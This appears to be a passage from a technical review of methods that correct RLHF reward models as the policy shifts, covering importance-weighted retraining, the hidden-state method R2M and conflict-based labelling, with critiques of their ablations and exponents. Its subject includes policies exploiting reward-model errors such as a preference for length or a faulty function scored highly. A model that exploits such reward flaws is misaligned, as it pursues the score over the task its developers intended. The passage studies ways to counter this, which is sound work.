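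GPT-4's ratings matched human labellers' ratings 84–90% of the time, depending on the rating, so Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 for further experiments. Their rule misses errors that all the reward models share. The conflict score can catch some of these errors, but only if the policy rarely produces the overrated response.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues collect no new labels. They retrain the reward model on its original comparisons, but give more weight to those between responses that the current policy is likely to write. The importance weight of a comparison is

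$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\phi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. With this weight, the average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on pairs from the current policy. People's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out.

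In the earlier example about answer length, the probabilities of 400-word and 500-word answers each rose from 0.5% to 49.5%, so a comparison between the two gets a weight of $99^2$, or 9,801. With unlimited data, the reweighted reward model would rank the long answers correctly. But a dataset of 278,496 pairs would contain only about 14 such comparisons, and the new ranking would depend almost entirely on their labels. Weighting can't add information about responses that are missing from the data, and it repeats any mistakes in the labels.

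The training loop has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the original comparisons with equal weights.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, using a KL penalty that measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage.
3. Calculate new weights with the updated policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
4. Reset the critic and the optimiser, then return to step 2.

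Three stages took 653 minutes, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO. Most of the time went into generating responses, which both methods have to do.

The main test was summarising Reddit posts with a policy based on Pythia-1B. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs and also judged the results. It scored PPO's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, which rose to 73.6% with three stages of the new method. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with the new method.

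Single runs with other models and on a chatbot task showed gains of 3 to 28 points. The largest gain was for Pythia-2.8B, where PPO had a win rate of 47.3%, compared with 64.8% for DPO. Some of that gain may therefore reflect a poor PPO run.

### Which part of the method helps

The full method changes more than the reward model. To separate the effects of these changes, Ackermann and colleagues ran the following comparison on the summarisation task, with one run per version.

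| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the new KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference without correcting the reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points, which is 88% of the two-stage method's gain and 65% of the three-stage method's. Those methods' gains were larger by 1.1 and 4.2 points, respectively. Repeated runs of the main experiment had standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be chance, while the 4.2-point difference suggests a real improvement.

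The effect of the KL reference follows from the formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. If every stage trains to that maximum, the policy after $m$ stages is

$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x, y) + \dots + r_m(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_1$ to $r_m$ are the reward models from the successive stages. If they are all the same, three stages are equivalent to one stage with a third of the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did find that a weaker penalty improved ordinary PPO, though not to the level of the full method.

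If the reward models differ, the policy in effect optimises their average, so errors that only one of them makes partly cancel, as they do in an ensemble. Retraining could therefore help just by producing a slightly different model each time, even if the importance weights had no effect.

### How much correction remains

The experiments with language models used a much weaker version of the weights. Let $P_\phi$ and $P_0$ be the probabilities of a pair of responses under the current and starting policies. The weight was

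$$w' = \left(\frac{P_\phi}{0.9\,P_0 + 0.1\,P_\phi}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The mixture in the denominator keeps the ratio below 10, and the exponent flattens it further. Both reduce the risk that a few comparisons dominate training. The table shows their effect for different values of $\log(P_\phi / P_0)$.

| Log-ratio | Full weight | Exponent of 0.001 only | Exponent and mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.905 | 0.905 |
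| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 1.010 | 1.002 |
| 100 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | 1.105 | 1.002 |

With the exponent alone, a log-ratio of 100 gives a weight of about 1.1. With both changes, no comparison can gain more than 0.23% in weight, since $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023. A comparison that the current policy is extremely unlikely to produce can still keep about 90% of its weight. Unless the log-ratios are far larger than these, the new reward model learns from almost the same data as the old one. The proof that reweighting finds the best reward model for the current policy applies to the full weights, not to these modified weights.

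Ackermann and colleagues use an exponent of 0.001 for their 106-token chatbot responses, which they suggest roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. That exponent is five to nine times too small to do so. The geometric mean would require 1/106, or about 0.009, for a single response, and about 0.005 for both responses together.

They also tried larger exponents without the mixture. Win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, a log-ratio of 100 gives a weight of 20, a substantial correction, but the win rate was no higher than at 0.001. The researchers didn't test an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model without weighting, so their results don't show that the weights contributed to the improvement.

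Full importance weighting may still work where the old data cover the new responses well. The simulation with points on a plane used the full weights. The retrained reward models were more accurate near the current policy, and after three stages the policy was close to the best possible one. The full weights are far more extreme for language models because their responses contain many tokens.

### Using the policy's hidden states

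*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step, again without new human labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy computes internally for each token of a response.

In an ordinary reward model, the final layer (the scoring head) turns a list of features, $H$, into a score. R2M adds a cross-attention module, which uses $H$ to decide which of the policy's hidden states are relevant and combines them into a second summary, $\hat{H}$. The scoring head then receives

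$$H_{\text{fin}} = (1 - \omega)\,\hat{H} + \omega H.$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 1, so the policy's hidden states have no influence at first. It then falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. After each policy update, R2M trains only the reward model's attention module and scoring head, which keeps the extra computation small.

R2M takes the preference labels for this training from the reward model. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss favors scores that make one response stand out from the rest of its group. Huang and colleagues describe this as widening the gaps between scores. But the loss first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so it affects their pattern rather than their overall spread. Making every gap ten times as wide would leave the loss unchanged.

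The table compares versions of R2M with RLOO. The first two columns give win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. The last column gives win rates against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

| Version | Llama-3-8B, chat | Qwen2.5-3B, chat | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO with a frozen reward model | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-labelling without hidden states | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
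| Hidden states without training | 24.4% | 15.8% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling without hidden states helped slightly on chat but lowered the summarisation result by 8.4 points. Adding hidden states without training the new module made every result worse. In a further test with the Llama policy, replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so R2M's gain depends on the information in the hidden states.

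Removing the loss on self-labelled pairs reduced the Llama result from 34.5% to 31.5%, so about half of the gain over RLOO remained without any preference pairs. Removing the other loss instead reduced it to 32.3%.

### Whether self-labelling can correct an error

Suppose the faulty Python function scores 2.0, the correct one scores 1.0, and these are the highest and lowest scores in the group. R2M then labels the faulty function as preferred. The reward model already gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and training on this pair can only raise that incorrect figure.

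Training on self-labelled pairs can still correct the reward model's mistakes on other pairs. If most of the self-labelled pairs are in the right order, the attention module can learn which hidden states accompany good responses and use them to improve the ranking of pairs closer in quality. Occasional wrong labels may partly cancel out, but if long answers score highest on most prompts, training on the labels will repeatedly push the reward model to prefer length.

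R2M corrected some of the reward model's errors. On 1,024 UltraFeedback test pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. The chat responses were also shorter than RLOO's, so there was no sign that self-labelling had reinforced a preference for length. However, the accuracy test used fixed pairs rather than the policies' own responses.

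The hidden states may help not only by tracking changes in the policy but also by giving the reward model a second representation of each response, from a capable language model, Llama-3-8B. Huang and colleagues found that, in Llama-3-8B's deeper layers, preferred responses tended to resemble one another more than they resembled rejected ones. The ablations don't include a version that uses hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy. If that version worked as well, the benefit would come from the second representation and not from tracking changes in the policy.

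### Costs and assumptions compared with filtering

Filtering also relies on assumptions about where the reward model is wrong, but it uses them to decide what to leave out.

| Approach | New judgements from outside the reward model | Main cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | Many | Labelling in every round | Labellers can judge the policy's responses |
| Conflict-based labelling | Some | Several responses per prompt, plus labels | Serious errors appear as conflicts |
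| Importance weighting | None | Retraining, about 19% more time in the test | The old data cover the new responses |
| R2M | None | Small updates at every step | The highest and lowest scores are usually in the right order |
| Prompt filtering | Usually none, though SEAM needs reference answers | Choosing the prompts, and losing some of them | Errors are concentrated on identifiable prompts |
| Response filtering | None | Generating responses that training doesn't use | Rank or uncertainty shows which scores are reliable |

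R2M and Policy Filtration make nearly the same assumption about extreme scores, but R2M is riskier if those scores are unreliable. If a bad response has the highest score, Policy Filtration gives it more influence on the policy but leaves the reward model unchanged. R2M also trains the reward model on it, so the error can spread to other prompts.

Correcting the reward model lets the policy keep training on difficult prompts, which may justify the cost of labelling for subjective tasks such as creative writing. For maths and programming, moving the prompts to a training stage with automatic checks is probably cheaper than training the reward model to score the answers.

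Lu and colleagues used 1,000 human-annotated comparisons to remove questions, but they could have added them to the reward model's training data instead. The new comparisons might have little effect alongside the 100,000 existing pairs unless they received extra weight. Liu and colleagues found large gains from random labels, but their reward model was small and had deliberate gaps in its training, so a stronger one might improve less.

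Developers who collect fresh comparisons can set some aside and use them to measure the mismatch rate before and after updating the reward model. Importance weighting and R2M produce no new human judgements, so developers who use either method would still need people to compare some of the policy's current responses to check whether the correction worked.
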